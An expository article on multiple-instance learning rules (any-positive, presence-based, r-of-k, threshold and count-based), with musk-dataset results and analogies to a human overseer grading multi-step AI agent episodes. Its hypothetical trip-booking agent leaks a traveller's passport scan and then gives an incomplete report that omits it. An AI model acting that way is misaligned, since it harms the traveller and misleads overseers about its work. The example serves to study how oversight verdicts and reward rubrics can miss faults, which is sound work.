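# Alternatives to the Any-Positive Rule in Multiple-Instance Learning

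## Multiple-instance learning and the any-positive rule

Multiple-instance learning is a form of machine learning in which the training examples are groups of items, called bags, and each bag has a single label, the bag label. Each item in a bag is an instance, usually a list of numbers (a feature vector). In ordinary supervised learning every item has its own label, such as whether an email is spam, but in multiple-instance learning the instances come without labels. The usual task is to predict the labels of new bags, though sometimes people also want to know which instances were responsible for a bag's label. Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, define a bag as a multiset, so the same instance may occur in it more than once, which matters for rules that count instances.

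Learning from such data requires assuming some relation between the instances in a bag and the bag's label. Researchers call this the multi-instance (MI) assumption, and "rule" is a short name for it. The first rule proposed, still the best known, is that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is positive. Foulds and Frank call it the standard MI assumption, but "any-positive rule" is more descriptive.

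The same difficulty arises when a person oversees an AI agent on a task with many steps and gives only one verdict, pass or fail, at the end. The episode is the bag, its steps are the instances, and the verdict is the bag label. To learn from such verdicts which steps were bad, one has to assume something about how the overseer got from the steps to the verdict.

### The musk problem

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduced the problem with the example of a locksmith who must work out what shape of key opens a supply room without access to its door. Each member of the office staff has a key chain with at least one key that opens the room, but they hand over whole chains without pointing out the right key.

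Their real interest was in drugs. A drug molecule typically works by fitting into a pocket on a much larger molecule, and whether it fits depends on its shape. But a molecule's bonds rotate, and each combination of bond angles gives it a different shape, called a conformation. A molecule with n rotatable bonds has on the order of 3ⁿ locally stable conformations, of which only those with low energy are likely to bind. Chemists can observe that the molecule is active, but not which conformation made it active.

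Dietterich and colleagues used synthetic musks as their test case because the published literature contained many musk compounds and similar compounds with no musk smell. Human judges had decided which compounds smelled of musk. The researchers described each conformation by 162 distances from a central point to the molecule's surface, plus four numbers for the position of an oxygen atom. The smaller data set, Musk 1, has 92 molecules (47 of them musks) and 476 conformations. Musk 2 has 102 molecules (39 musks) and 6,598 conformations. Its bags average about 65 instances, compared with about five in Musk 1.

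Chemistry supplied the rule. If a molecule is active, at least one of its conformations must bind, and if it is inactive, none of them does. Write g(x) for the hidden label of an instance x, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The label of a bag X = {x₁, …, xₙ} is then

Y(X) = g(x₁) ∨ g(x₂) ∨ … ∨ g(xₙ),

where ∨ means "or". Taking the maximum of the hidden labels gives the same result. In the musk work, g equals 1 for every conformation inside a certain box in feature space, that is, for every conformation whose measurements stay within set bounds. A region like this, which picks out one kind of instance, is a concept. A positive instance in a positive bag is a witness, a term that Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, take over from earlier papers. The donors of the musk data even made the rule part of the task: according to the UCI Machine Learning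 Repository's *Musk (Version 1)* (1994), a classifier should call a molecule a musk if any of its conformations counts as one, and a non-musk if none does.

### What a learner can infer from each label

If a bag is negative, every instance in it is negative, because the bag's label is the "or" of the hidden instance labels. A negative bag of 65 conformations therefore amounts to 65 labelled negative examples.

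From a positive bag label, the learner can infer only that the bag contains at least one positive instance, or witness. A bag of ten instances has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of hidden labels. A positive bag label rules out only the all-negative combination, leaving 1,023, whereas a negative bag label determines every instance's label.

Comparing bags makes learning possible. The correct concept must cover at least one instance in every positive bag and none in any negative bag, and few regions of feature space do both. The most successful algorithm of Dietterich and colleagues, iterated discrimination, searches for such a region. It grows a box from a single point, looking for the smallest one that covers at least one conformation of every musk and no conformation of any non-musk. It then widens the box by a statistical correction, because the smallest box was too narrow for new molecules.

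On Musk 2, iterated discrimination classified 89.2% of molecules correctly in ten-fold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating). Three other box-learning methods, which treated every conformation of a musk as a positive example, scored between 66.7% and 75.5%. A standard decision-tree learner scored 58.8%, slightly below the 61.8% from calling every molecule a non-musk. Most of its errors were false positives. It labelled 35 of the 63 non-musks as musks, because one wrongly accepted conformation makes the whole molecule positive. The tree also lacked the built-in preference for boxes, so the comparison among box learners is a fairer test of how much the bags matter. On Musk 1, which has small bags, the best of the three box methods that ignored the bags came within about two points of iterated discrimination, a gap too small to be meaningful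 with 92 molecules.

Errors on single instances are lopsided in the same way. Once a classifier finds one witness in a positive bag, its mistakes on the other instances don't affect the bag's label, but a single false alarm in a negative bag makes the label wrong. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a classifier that misclassifies 1% of the instances in every negative bag gets 99% of those instances right but every one of those bags wrong. Suppose an overseer uses an automatic checker that raises a false alarm on 1% of sound steps, independently from step to step. A flawless episode of ten steps then passes about 90% of the time, and one of a hundred steps about 37%.

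### Which side counts as positive

The rule is asymmetric, and Foulds and Frank note that swapping the positive and negative labels changes its meaning. "An episode fails if any step is bad" means the same as "an episode succeeds only if all its steps are sound", but not the same as "an episode succeeds if any attempt works".

The any-positive rule commonly applies to both failures and successes. When an agent moves money between accounts, one wrong transfer makes the episode fail, so the positive instance is a faulty step and the positive bag is a failed episode. When an agent tries five patches on a broken program, one working patch is enough, so the positive instance is a successful attempt and the positive bag is a successful episode. The formula is the same in both cases, but a pass is more informative for the transfers and a fail is more informative for the patches. If the transfers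 pass, every step was correct, whereas a fail shows only that at least one step was faulty. If the patches fail, none of them worked, whereas a pass doesn't show which attempt worked.

The any-positive rule is also monotone, so adding an instance can never turn a positive bag negative. The effect depends on the same choice of which outcome counts as positive. An episode with one fault stays positive despite any later good work if faults are positive, and an episode in which something worked stays positive despite any later failures if successes are.

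So the designer has to choose the positive side before training, and the data won't reveal a bad choice. If an overseer fails any episode that contains a fault, but the designer has made success the positive side, the learner will treat every step in a failed episode as bad. When one step in ten is at fault, it will train on the nine sound steps as examples of misconduct.

### Why researchers relaxed the rule

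In some domains one witness is plainly enough. A photograph shows a waterfall if and only if some segment of it shows a waterfall. Foulds and Frank set this beside the task of sorting photographs into beaches, deserts and oceans, where a desert has sand and no water, an ocean has water and no sand, and a beach has both. The rule for beaches is

beach(X) ⇔ (some x in X is sand) ∧ (some x in X is water),

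with "and" where the any-positive rule has "or". It is easy to check that the any-positive rule can't express this. Deserts are negative examples of beaches, so every sand segment in them must be negative, and oceans make every water segment negative in the same way. A beach photograph made up of sand and water segments then has no witness left. (A segment that happened to straddle the shoreline could serve as one, but that would be luck in how the software cut up the picture.)

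The any-positive rule fails in other ways in other domains. Carbonneau and colleagues observe that a car is evidence of a traffic jam but it takes many cars to make one, which calls for a threshold. In *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets*, Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014) mention that most social websites have a page on security settings, which doesn't make them websites about security. They also explain that the rule makes sense for molecules if the instances are conformations, but not if they are atoms, because no atom is active or inactive by itself and the activity comes from the arrangement. The right rule therefore depends on how the object is divided into instances as well as on the domain. An overseer faces the same issue in deciding whether a "step" is one tool call or a whole sub-task.

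The more surprising evidence came from the musk data, the rule's original application. In *Logistic Regression and Boosting for Labeled Bags of Instances*, Xu and Frank built models in which a molecule's probability of being a musk is an equally weighted average over its conformations. Chemically this looks wrong, since one binding shape should be enough. They compared their error rates with published figures for three other methods. Diverse Density, from Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997), searches for the point in feature space most likely to define the positive concept and follows a probabilistic version of the any-positive rule. The second method was a neural network that uses a soft version of the maximum to focus on the key instances, though Xu and Frank could not tell how its developers had estimated its error rates. The third was a support vector machine (a standard classifier) using the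 kernel, or similarity measure between bags, that Gartner, Flach and colleagues described in *Multi-Instance Kernels*. This kernel adds up the similarities between all pairs of instances from two bags. The table lists all these error rates alongside those of iterated discrimination.

| Method | How it combines instances | Error, Musk 1 | Error, Musk 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated discrimination | any-positive | 7.6% | 10.8% |
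| Diverse Density | any-positive, probabilistic | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| Neural network | soft maximum | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Logistic regression, arithmetic mean | average | 13.3% | 15.9% |
| Boosted decision trees | average | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| Support vector machine with bag kernel | sum over all pairs | 13.6% | 12.0% |

The accuracies of Diverse Density and averaged logistic regression differ by about two molecules on Musk 1 and by less than two, in the other direction, on Musk 2. Iterated discrimination has the lowest error on both sets. Its Musk 1 score is optimistic, however, because Dietterich and colleagues chose its settings to maximise that same cross-validated accuracy. They also used settings from Musk 1 on Musk 2, and the two sets share 72 molecules. Foulds and Frank conclude that the any-positive rule may matter less for the musk problem than its inventors thought. That seems fair,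 and about as strong a conclusion as data sets this small can support.

*Supervised Versus Multiple Instance Learning* (Ray and Craven, 2005) examined whether special algorithms were necessary by comparing ordinary supervised learners with their MI versions across several domains. In several of these, an ordinary learner beat every MI algorithm tested, although some MI algorithms did consistently better than their ordinary counterparts. Ordinary learners can work when each instance is given its bag's label because the any-positive rule guarantees that the labels from negative bags are correct. The only errors are negative instances labeled positive, and learning theory has tools for this kind of one-sided noise. Ordinary learners also improved when the researchers penalized false positives more heavily.

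### An assumption about the domain and an algorithm that relies on it

These results are confusing only when "the any-positive rule" is used to mean two things at once. It can be a claim about a domain, such as that a musk smells because one of its shapes binds, and the truth of that claim doesn't depend on what software anyone runs. It can also describe how an algorithm computes a bag label from instances, for example by taking the highest instance score.

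A method can work in a domain that obeys the any-positive rule without using the rule itself. Foulds and Frank show this for the kernel of Gartner and colleagues. With a suitable setting, the kernel can separate the positive from the negative bags in any domain that obeys the rule, provided that the instances themselves are separable. Yet the kernel doesn't use the rule. It is equivalent to adding up the transformed feature vectors in each bag and comparing the totals. Its success in a domain is therefore no evidence that the domain is any-positive. A model may also break the rule by accident, without its designers noticing.

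Cheplygina and colleagues warn about a related habit, in which researchers take a method that does well on molecules and apply it to images without examining its assumption. With agents, whether the assumption holds depends on how the overseer judges. One can find out whether she fails an episode for a single fault by asking her or by studying her verdicts. Changing whether the learner scores an episode by its worst step doesn't change how she judges.

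### A trip in ten steps

Consider an agent that books a trip for a traveller.

1. It reads the traveller's request.
2. It searches for flights.
3. It compares fares.
4. It selects a flight on the wrong date.
5. It notices the mistake and changes the date.
6. It pays for the flight.
7. It reserves a hotel room.
8. It emails a scan of the traveller's passport, meant for the hotel, to the wrong address.
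9. It books a transfer from the airport.
10. It reports to the traveller that everything is booked.

The overseer reads the record and gives one verdict. A faulty step is a positive instance, and a failed episode is a positive bag. Steps 4 and 8 are faulty, so the hidden labels are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Their maximum is 1, so the episode fails under the any-positive rule. Step 10 is debatable because the bookings it reports do exist, but it leaves out the passport scan. A stricter overseer might count that omission as a third fault, but the verdict would be the same.

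The correction in step 5 does not change the verdict, because the rule is monotone and step 5 only adds a sound step. The rule also gives both faults equal weight, although the wrong date did the traveller no harm and the passport scan is now in a stranger's inbox. If the agent had sent the scan to the right address, the episode would still fail because of step 4.

Many overseers would disagree with that last result. An overseer who forgives mistakes that the agent repairs would pass the trip if the scan had been sent correctly, but would fail the trip as it actually went. An overseer who forgives nothing would also fail the actual trip, so the designer can't tell from that verdict which kind of overseer gave it. To find out, the designer needs the overseer's verdict on a trip where the agent gets the date wrong and corrects it, but sends the passport scan correctly.

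## Rules that require several kinds of instance: presence-based and r-of-k

A beach photograph has to show both sand and water, and an agent hasn't finished booking a trip until it has both paid and told the traveller. In neither case does one instance decide the label. The simplest rule for such cases comes from Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer (2003), in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*. It uses a set C of required concepts, and a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one instance of each of them:

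Y(X) = 1 ⇔ Δ(X, c) ≥ 1 for every c in C,

where Δ(X, c) is the number of instances in the bag X that belong to concept c. This is the presence-based rule. To picture it, give the locksmith's door several locks. A key chain is now useful only if it has at least one key for every lock. With a single lock the rule is the any-positive rule again. Extra keys do no harm, so the presence-based rule is also monotone.

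The rule has a compact form in terms of hidden labels. Let g_c(x) equal 1 if instance x belongs to concept c and 0 otherwise. The any-positive rule takes the maximum of one such label over the bag. The presence-based rule takes a maximum for each concept and then the minimum of the results:

Y(X) = min over c of (max over x of g_c(x)).

Zhang's *Generalized Multi-Instance Learning* also writes the rule as a minimum over concepts. Its example is a photograph that counts as "Arctic" because it shows both a bear and ice.

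### Why one score per instance is not enough

Weidmann and colleagues point out that a learner can't find the required concepts by looking for instances that never occur in negative bags. For example, sand is a required concept for beaches, but it also appears in desert photographs, which are negative examples.

No choice of instance scores solves this problem. Suppose the door needs a key to lock A and a key to lock B, and a model gives every key to lock A the score a and every key to lock B the score b. The chain {A, B} opens the door, but {A, A} and {B, B} don't. If the model uses the highest score on the chain, {A, B} gets the larger of a and b, which is also the score of one of the chains that fail. If the model adds the scores and compares the total with a threshold θ, rejecting {A, A} and {B, B} requires 2a < θ and 2b < θ. Together these imply a + b < θ, so the model also rejects {A,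 B}. Averaging fails in the same way, since all three chains have two keys. The model needs a separate score for each lock, or some way for one key's score to depend on the other keys.

The labels are also less informative than under the any-positive rule. With two required concepts, a bag of ten instances has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible arrangements if each instance belongs to one concept, the other, or neither. A positive label leaves 57,002 of them and a negative label leaves 2,047, whereas a negative label under the any-positive rule leaves only one.

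Rymarczyk, Borowa and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Self-Attention for Weakly-supervised Image Classification using Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, tested neural networks on this rule using bags of about ten images of handwritten digits. A bag was positive if it contained at least one 9 and at least one 7. The baseline, attention pooling, scores each image separately, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and classifies the weighted average of the image features. The researchers' model first applies self-attention, which adjusts each image's features based on the other images in the bag. It had a higher AUC than the baseline, but the statistical test was lenient, with five repetitions and a significance level of 0.1.

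In one of their examples, a negative bag contained a 7 but no 9. The baseline, attention pooling, put 38% of the total weight on the 7 and classified the bag as positive, while the self-attention model put 7% on it and correctly classified the bag as negative. The proof above doesn't strictly apply to attention pooling, because it averages whole feature vectors, and a vector can encode both "contains a 9" and "contains a 7". Attention pooling could therefore represent the rule in principle, but with at most 500 training bags it learned the rule less well than the self-attention model did.

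### Pass marks and repulsion points

Under the presence-based rule, one missing concept makes the bag negative. *On Generalized Multiple-Instance Learning* (Scott and Zhang, 2003) relaxes this requirement. Its model, which Foulds and Frank call GMIL, has k target points in feature space, and a bag is positive if it has instances near at least r of them. "Near" means that every feature lies within a set distance of the target's value, so the region around each target point is a box. The rule is presence-based when r = k, and when r = 1 it is the any-positive rule with a positive region that may consist of several boxes.

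Tao, Scott and colleagues (2004), in *SVM-Based Generalized Multiple-Instance Learning via Approximate Box Counting*, explain why r might be set between 1 and k. If the instances are regions of an image and the task is to recognise a face, the required concepts might be two eye-shaped regions, a mouth-shaped one, and so on. Sunglasses may hide the eyes in one picture, and a scarf may hide the mouth in another. A presence-based rule would reject both pictures, but a rule that requires most of the parts, whichever they are, would accept them.

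The extended version adds k′ repulsion points, which a positive bag should stay away from. The literature contains two versions of how they enter the rule, and they are not equivalent. Let aᵢ = 1 if some instance is near target point i, and bⱼ = 1 if some instance is near repulsion point j. Foulds and Frank describe separate limits:

a₁ + … + a_k ≥ r and b₁ + … + b_k′ ≤ s.

Tao and colleagues, like Zhang, describe a single score, in which avoiding a repulsion point earns as much as reaching a target point:

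a₁ + … + a_k + (1 − b₁) + … + (1 − b_k′) ≥ r.

A single score and separate limits agree when a bag must reach every target and avoid every repulsion point. Otherwise, a single score lets a bag make up for touching a repulsion point by reaching one more target, while separate limits don't.

Repulsion points also make the rule non-monotonic, because adding an instance can now turn a positive bag negative. Rymarczyk and colleagues mention a medical example, a scoring system for gut biopsies that assigns a score of 2 when white blood cells have infiltrated more than half of the crypts (small glands in the gut lining) and there is no ulceration or damage to the surface tissue. One patch of ulcerated tissue rules out that score, whatever the rest of the sample looks like.

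### GMIL-1

Scott and Zhang's algorithm for learning these rules, GMIL-1, makes a feature out of every possible box and uses a standard learner to find the useful ones. It works in three steps.

1. Round every feature to one of the values 0, 1, …, s, so that the feature space becomes a grid with d dimensions, and list every box on the grid.
2. Turn each bag into a long list of yes/no attributes. For each box there is one attribute that equals 1 if some instance of the bag lies in the box, and a second that equals 1 if none does.
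3. Train the Winnow algorithm on these lists.

Winnow gives each attribute a weight, starting at 1, and calls a bag positive if the weights of the attributes that equal 1 add up to at least θ. When it wrongly rejects a positive bag, it multiplies those weights by a factor such as 2, and when it wrongly accepts a negative bag, it divides them by the same factor. The weights are never negative, so Winnow can't lower the sum when a bag has an instance in a forbidden box. GMIL-1 therefore needs the second attribute, which adds to the sum when none of the bag's instances are in the box.

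An r-of-k rule is a weighted sum of this type, with equal weights on the right attributes and negligible weights on all the others. Winnow is good at ignoring irrelevant attributes. When bags arrive one at a time, Tao and colleagues' bound on its mistakes grows in proportion to r(k + k′)d log s, so doubling the number of dimensions, d, only doubles the bound.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. Along one dimension a box is an interval, and s + 1 grid values allow (s + 2)(s + 1)/2 intervals, counting those that contain a single value. Ten grid values therefore give 55 intervals. A box combines any one interval from each dimension, so there are 55ᵈ boxes, which is 3,025 in two dimensions and about 503 million in five. The musk data have 166 features, which would give roughly 10²⁸⁹ boxes. GMIL-1 saves some work by merging boxes that contain exactly the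 same training instances, but its running time is still exponential in d.

Tao and colleagues avoided listing the boxes. A support vector machine needs only a similarity between each pair of bags, and the similarity that corresponds to GMIL-1's attributes is the number of boxes that contain at least one instance from each bag. This number is easy to compute for two single points. On a scale from 0 to 9, an interval containing both 3 and 5 must start at 0, 1, 2 or 3 and end at 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 intervals. The counts for the separate dimensions are then multiplied. Whole bags are harder because the same box may contain several pairs of points but must be counted only once. Tao and colleagues proved that computing the exact number is #P-complete, which means that nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. They therefore estimated it by random sampling, to within 10% with a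 probability of 99%.

Their experiments compared this kernel with GMIL-1 and two methods that assume the any-positive rule, Diverse Density and its refinement EM-DD. The table gives the error rates on unseen bags.

| Task | Kernel | GMIL-1 | EM-DD | Diverse Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of sunsets | 8.8% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| Photographs of a field without sky | 10.8% | 13.4% | 21.5% | 18.1% |
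| Simulated drug, 4 binding sites, 5 dimensions | 20.5% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Simulated drug, 5 binding sites, 10 dimensions | 17.5% | too slow | 22.3% | 21.6% |
| Simulated drug, 5 binding sites, 20 dimensions | 20.7% | too slow | 26.8% | 25.5% |

All the methods do about equally well on sunset photographs, where one sunset region is enough to make a photograph positive. The any-positive methods do much worse on "a field without sky", which needs a repulsion point. But only about 50 of the 720 test photographs in that task were positive, so a program that rejected every photograph would have had an error of about 7%, lower than any method in the table. Nearly half the photographs in the training sets were positive, so training did not favor rejecting so often. Still, the error rates don't show how many of the 50 positive photographs each method found.

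In the drug tasks, a simulated molecule was active only if it bound at every site, which is a presence-based rule. The any-positive methods still had slightly lower errors than the kernel in five dimensions, and the kernel did better only in ten and twenty. Matching the rule to the domain seems to help, but not always enough to show in the results.

The kernel first did badly on the musk data, with errors of 17.6% on Musk 1 and 22.7% on Musk 2. The data have so many dimensions that a bag shares far more boxes with itself than with any other bag, often by a factor of around 10⁵⁰, so the support vector machine treated every molecule as unlike every other. After the researchers compressed these counts, the errors fell to 12.0% and 11.8%.

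### What r-of-k rules and count-based rules can each express

Weidmann and colleagues extended the presence-based rule by counting instances. Their count-based rule sets a minimum tᵢ and a maximum zᵢ number of instances for each concept, and a bag is positive if every count lies within its limits. A maximum of zero forbids a concept, so count-based rules can include repulsion points. Foulds and Frank conclude that neither count-based rules nor GMIL rules are strictly more general.

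GMIL can't express rules that count instances, such as "at least two approvals" or "no more than three retries". It labels a bag based only on which boxes the bag touches. A bag with one copy of an instance touches the same boxes as a bag with two copies, so both must get the same label.

For the converse, consider the rule that a bag is positive if it contains at least two of the kinds A, B and C. The bags {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} are all positive, and each kind is missing from one of them, so a count-based rule must set all three minimums to zero. Its maximums must also allow one instance of each kind. The bag {A} then satisfies every limit, so the count-based rule labels it positive even though it contains only one of the three kinds.

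This second argument depends on A, B and C being the only concepts available. If a concept may be any region of feature space, one can define the concepts "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C" and require all three. This presence-based rule accepts exactly the bags with at least two of the three kinds. The same construction works for any r and k, because a bag contains at least r of k kinds exactly when every group of k − r + 1 kinds has a member in the bag. But a seven-of-ten rule needs 210 such concepts, and if each concept has to be a single box, as in GMIL, a union like "A or B" usually doesn't qualify. Tao and colleagues are more careful here than Foulds and Frank, and call the face with hidden parts "difficult" rather than impossible for count-based rules.

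Foulds and Frank describe a rule that covers both families, which Tao and colleagues proposed in another 2004 paper. A concept is satisfied if the number of its instances in the bag lies between tᵢ and zᵢ. A bag is positive if it satisfies at least r of k concepts and at most s of k′ repulsion concepts. Setting every tᵢ to 1 and removing the maximums zᵢ gives GMIL, and setting r = k with no repulsion concepts gives the count-based rule. To learn the general rule, Tao and colleagues changed their kernel to also account for the number of instances in each box.

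Later work has moved away from boxes. Doran, Latham and Ray, in *A Unifying Framework for Learning Bag Labels from Generalized Multiple-Instance Data*, treat each bag as a probability distribution over instances. They show that kernels based on the distance between two such distributions can represent any rule that requires some types of instance and forbids others, such as the rule that a "sunny beach" has sand and sea but no clouds.

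### Checklists and rubrics as verdict rules

An overseer who passes an episode only if it contains every step on a list is using a presence-based rule, with success as the positive label. An overseer who requires at least a set number of the steps, such as seven out of ten, is using an r-of-k rule. Steps that must not occur are repulsion points.

In the ten-step trip example, the checklist has three items: the agent compared fares, made the booking and sent the traveller a confirmation. Steps 3, 6 and 10 satisfy these items, so the episode passes. In step 8 the agent sent the passport scan to a stranger, but this doesn't change the verdict. No item on the checklist concerns it, and the rule is monotone, so once every item is satisfied, misconduct in other steps can't make the episode fail.

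If a fourth item requires the agent to ask for the traveller's approval before paying, the episode fails for a reason unrelated to step 8, because none of the ten steps asks for approval. This failure has no witness, since its cause is a missing step. A learner that looks for a bad step to explain the verdict will pick one anyway. It might pick step 8 and be right by luck, or it might pick the payment in step 6, which should have come after the approval.

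If the overseer also forbids sending personal documents to the wrong person, the verdict depends on how she combines the items. The table compares the actual trip with two variants.

| Verdict rule | Trip as it happened | Scan sent correctly | Approval asked, scan leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four required items | fail | fail | pass |
| Three of the four | pass | pass | pass |
| Three of the four, and no leak | fail | pass | fail |
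| Four of five points, one of them for not leaking | fail | pass | pass |

The last two rows show the separate limits and the single score described earlier. Both give the same result for the trip as it happened and for the trip with the scan sent correctly. But under the single score, an agent that asks for approval can leak a passport and still pass. Few overseers would want this, and it happens because the score gives a point for each good thing, including the absence of a bad one.

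A rubric can also give its items different weights, and Winnow learns rules of this kind. Suppose the booking is worth 4 points, the approval 2, and the fare comparison and the confirmation 1 each, with a pass mark of 5 out of 8. The booking is then essential, even without being labelled so, because the other items add up to only 4. In general, an item is essential exactly when the others can't reach the pass mark together. A penalty works as a veto only if it exceeds the gap between full marks and the pass mark, here 3 points. With a 3-point penalty for a leak, an otherwise perfect episode still passes with exactly 5, whereas with a 4-point penalty every episode with a leak fails.

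The same choice arises when developers use a rubric to reward a language model in training. If they require every item, an answer that meets nine items out of ten earns no more than one that meets none, so the reward gives the model little guidance until it is nearly perfect. A weighted sum gives partial credit, but it lets many easy items outweigh a hard one that matters more. Requiring the essential items and adding up the rest partly avoids both problems, provided the developers choose the essential items correctly.

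GMIL-1 lists boxes only because it doesn't know what kinds of instance matter, so an overseer who writes her rubric down saves the learner most of that work. If she hasn't written it down but the designer can list, say, 30 kinds of step that might matter to her, Winnow needs 60 attributes instead of hundreds of millions. However, a kind of step missing from the list can't affect the learned verdict. If the designer never thought of misdirected emails, the learned rubric would pass the trip, even if the overseer had failed every episode with a leak.

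## Threshold and count-based rules

An overseer with a checklist notes whether a kind of step occurred and ignores how often. For some verdicts the number matters. One failed search is normal for an agent, whereas twenty in a row suggest that it is stuck. A company may want one approval for a small payment and two for a large one. Weidmann and colleagues write such requirements as limits on Δ(X, c), the number of instances in the bag X that belong to concept c. Their threshold rule sets a minimum tᵢ for each required concept cᵢ:

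Y(X) = 1 ⇔ Δ(X, cᵢ) ≥ tᵢ for every cᵢ in C.

The locksmith's door now has several locks of the same type, and all the keys have to turn at once, so two locks of one type take two keys. The count-based rule, which came up in the comparison with r-of-k rules, adds a maximum zᵢ:

Y(X) = 1 ⇔ tᵢ ≤ Δ(X, cᵢ) ≤ zᵢ for every cᵢ in C.

Foulds and Frank illustrate the maximum with a stingy jailer who won't open the door for anyone with too many keys of one type. The 2003 paper uses the example of a company that assigns each day's orders to its departments. A day is positive if every department had enough orders to work efficiently and none had more than it could handle. The orders are the instances, the day is the bag, and the departments are the concepts.

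### How the rules nest

All the rules so far that require every concept on a list are settings of the count-based rule.

| Rule | Concepts | Minimum tᵢ | Maximum zᵢ | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-positive | one | 1 | none | yes |
| Presence-based | one or more | 1 | none | yes |
| Threshold | one or more | any | none | yes |
| Count-based | one or more | any | any | no |

Each rule in the table is a special case of the one below it, so a learner for count-based rules can in principle learn all four. Each rule can also express concepts that the one above it can't, as the beach photographs showed for the presence-based rule. "At least two approvals" is a threshold rule, but a presence-based rule can't express it, for the same reason that GMIL can't. "At most three retries" is a count-based rule but not a threshold rule, because a threshold rule can't reject a bag for having too many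 instances of a concept.

The same point explains the last column. Adding an instance can raise a count but never lower it, so a bag that has reached its minimums continues to meet them. With a maximum, a bag that holds exactly zᵢ instances of a concept turns negative when one more arrives. An overseer who watches an episode live and fails it at the third fault can stop watching then, because nothing the agent does later can change the verdict. If she passes an episode only when the agent asks between one and three questions, she can't pass it before the last step.

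Some counting rules do not fit the table. Rules about shares, for example, need limits that grow with the bag. Suppose an episode passes when most of its steps are sound. An episode with one sound step and no faulty ones passes, and so does one with three sound steps and two faulty ones. Fixed limits on the two counts that admit both episodes must also admit an episode with one sound step and two faulty ones, because each count lies within the allowed range, even though most of that episode's steps are faulty.

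### Two-level classification

In 2003 Weidmann and colleagues knew of no method that could learn threshold or count-based rules. The learner must work out both which instances belong to which concept and how the counts determine the label. If the concepts were known, each bag could be replaced by a row of counts, and the rest would be ordinary supervised learning. Their method, two-level classification (TLC), finds candidate concepts with a decision tree, which splits instances into smaller and smaller groups by testing one attribute at a time.

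1. Give every instance its bag's label and pool the instances from all the bags. Weight each instance so that every bag has the same total weight. With one bag of two instances and one of eight, each instance weighs 2.5 in the small bag and 0.625 in the large one, and both bags weigh 5.
2. Grow a decision tree on the pooled instances. At each node, choose the attribute that best separates instances with positive labels from instances with negative labels. Stop splitting a node only when its instances weigh less than 2 in total, and don't prune the tree afterwards.
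3. Treat every node as a candidate concept, including the nodes in the middle of the tree. Replace each bag by a row of numbers, one per node, that counts how many of its instances reach the node. If a bag has three instances, the first question sends one of them left and two right, and a second question separates those two, the row is 3, 1, 2, 1, 1.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on these rows, using the true bag labels.

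Many of the instance labels in step 1 make no sense, because a patch of sand is neither a positive nor a negative example of a beach. This does little harm, since TLC never uses the tree to classify anything. The tree only has to divide the feature space into regions that include the relevant ones.

For step 4 the researchers used boosted decision stumps. A stump tests a single condition, such as whether node 7 holds at least four instances, and boosting adds up the weighted results of several stumps. This sum can represent a count-based rule. For each concept, one stump can add a point when the count reaches tᵢ, and another can subtract one when the count exceeds zᵢ. The total then equals the number of concepts only if every count is within its limits. Two concepts require four stumps, and the researchers allowed ten.

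They considered clustering instances instead of growing a tree, but clustering would ignore the bag labels. Foulds and Frank describe a later method, the constructive clustering ensemble, that uses clusters and records only whether a bag has an instance in each. This suits presence-based rules, but the method was less accurate on presence-based data than TLC with attribute selection, which repeatedly drops attributes whose removal improves cross-validation accuracy.

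### The 2003 experiments

Weidmann and colleagues tested TLC mainly on artificial data, where they knew which rule held. Each instance was a string of bits. The first five or ten bits determined whether the instance belonged to a concept, and any others were noise. A bag with two concepts also contained 20 to 30 random instances that belonged to neither. The researchers made each negative bag by building a positive one and replacing instances so that at least one concept's condition failed, which kept the bag the same size. They trained on 50 positive and 50 negative bags, tested on 10,000 others, and repeated this with five training sets. Half the test bags were positive, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

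The table gives the average accuracy for two concepts and five relevant attributes. In the threshold data, a positive bag had at least four instances of one concept and at least two of the other. In the count-based data, it had exactly four and exactly two. The comparison method is a support vector machine with the bag kernel of Gartner and colleagues.

| Rule | Irrelevant attributes | Kernel SVM | TLC | TLC with attribute selection |
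|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 0 | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Presence-based | 5 | 81.2% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Presence-based | 10 | 79.2% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Threshold | 0 | 84.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold | 5 | 81.5% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Threshold | 10 | 81.6% | 84.7% | 100% |
| Exact count | 0 | 52.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Exact count | 5 | 52.7% | 57.9% | 85.2% |
| Exact count | 10 | 53.8% | 57.6% | 70.9% |

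Every method did well with a single concept, which is equivalent to the any-positive rule. Diverse Density scored at least 99.4%, TLC at least 94% and the kernel SVM between 91% and 96%. Diverse Density couldn't handle a second concept, and the researchers left it out of the comparisons on the rest of the artificial data.

The kernel SVM reached 79% to 89% on all the presence-based and threshold data, but never more than 56% on exact counts. Both results follow from the kernel summing over pairs of instances, which makes the SVM's score for a bag a sum with one term per instance. Negative bags in the presence-based and threshold data have too few instances of some concept, and a sum usually detects this. For exact counts, suppose three bags differ only in having three, four and five copies of the same instance, with filler making up the difference. Each swap of filler for a copy changes the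 sum by the same amount, so the score of the bag with four copies is the average of the other two, and no cut-off can accept that bag while rejecting both of the others.

TLC reached about 95% to 99.6% on exact counts with five relevant attributes and no irrelevant ones, and 88% to 93% with ten relevant attributes. Adding five irrelevant attributes reduced this to 54% to 58% without attribute selection. With selection and ten irrelevant attributes, it averaged 57% to 71%, with a standard deviation of up to 26 points across the five training sets. Selection evidently found the right attributes in some runs and missed them in others, so few individual runs scored near an average such as 70.9%.

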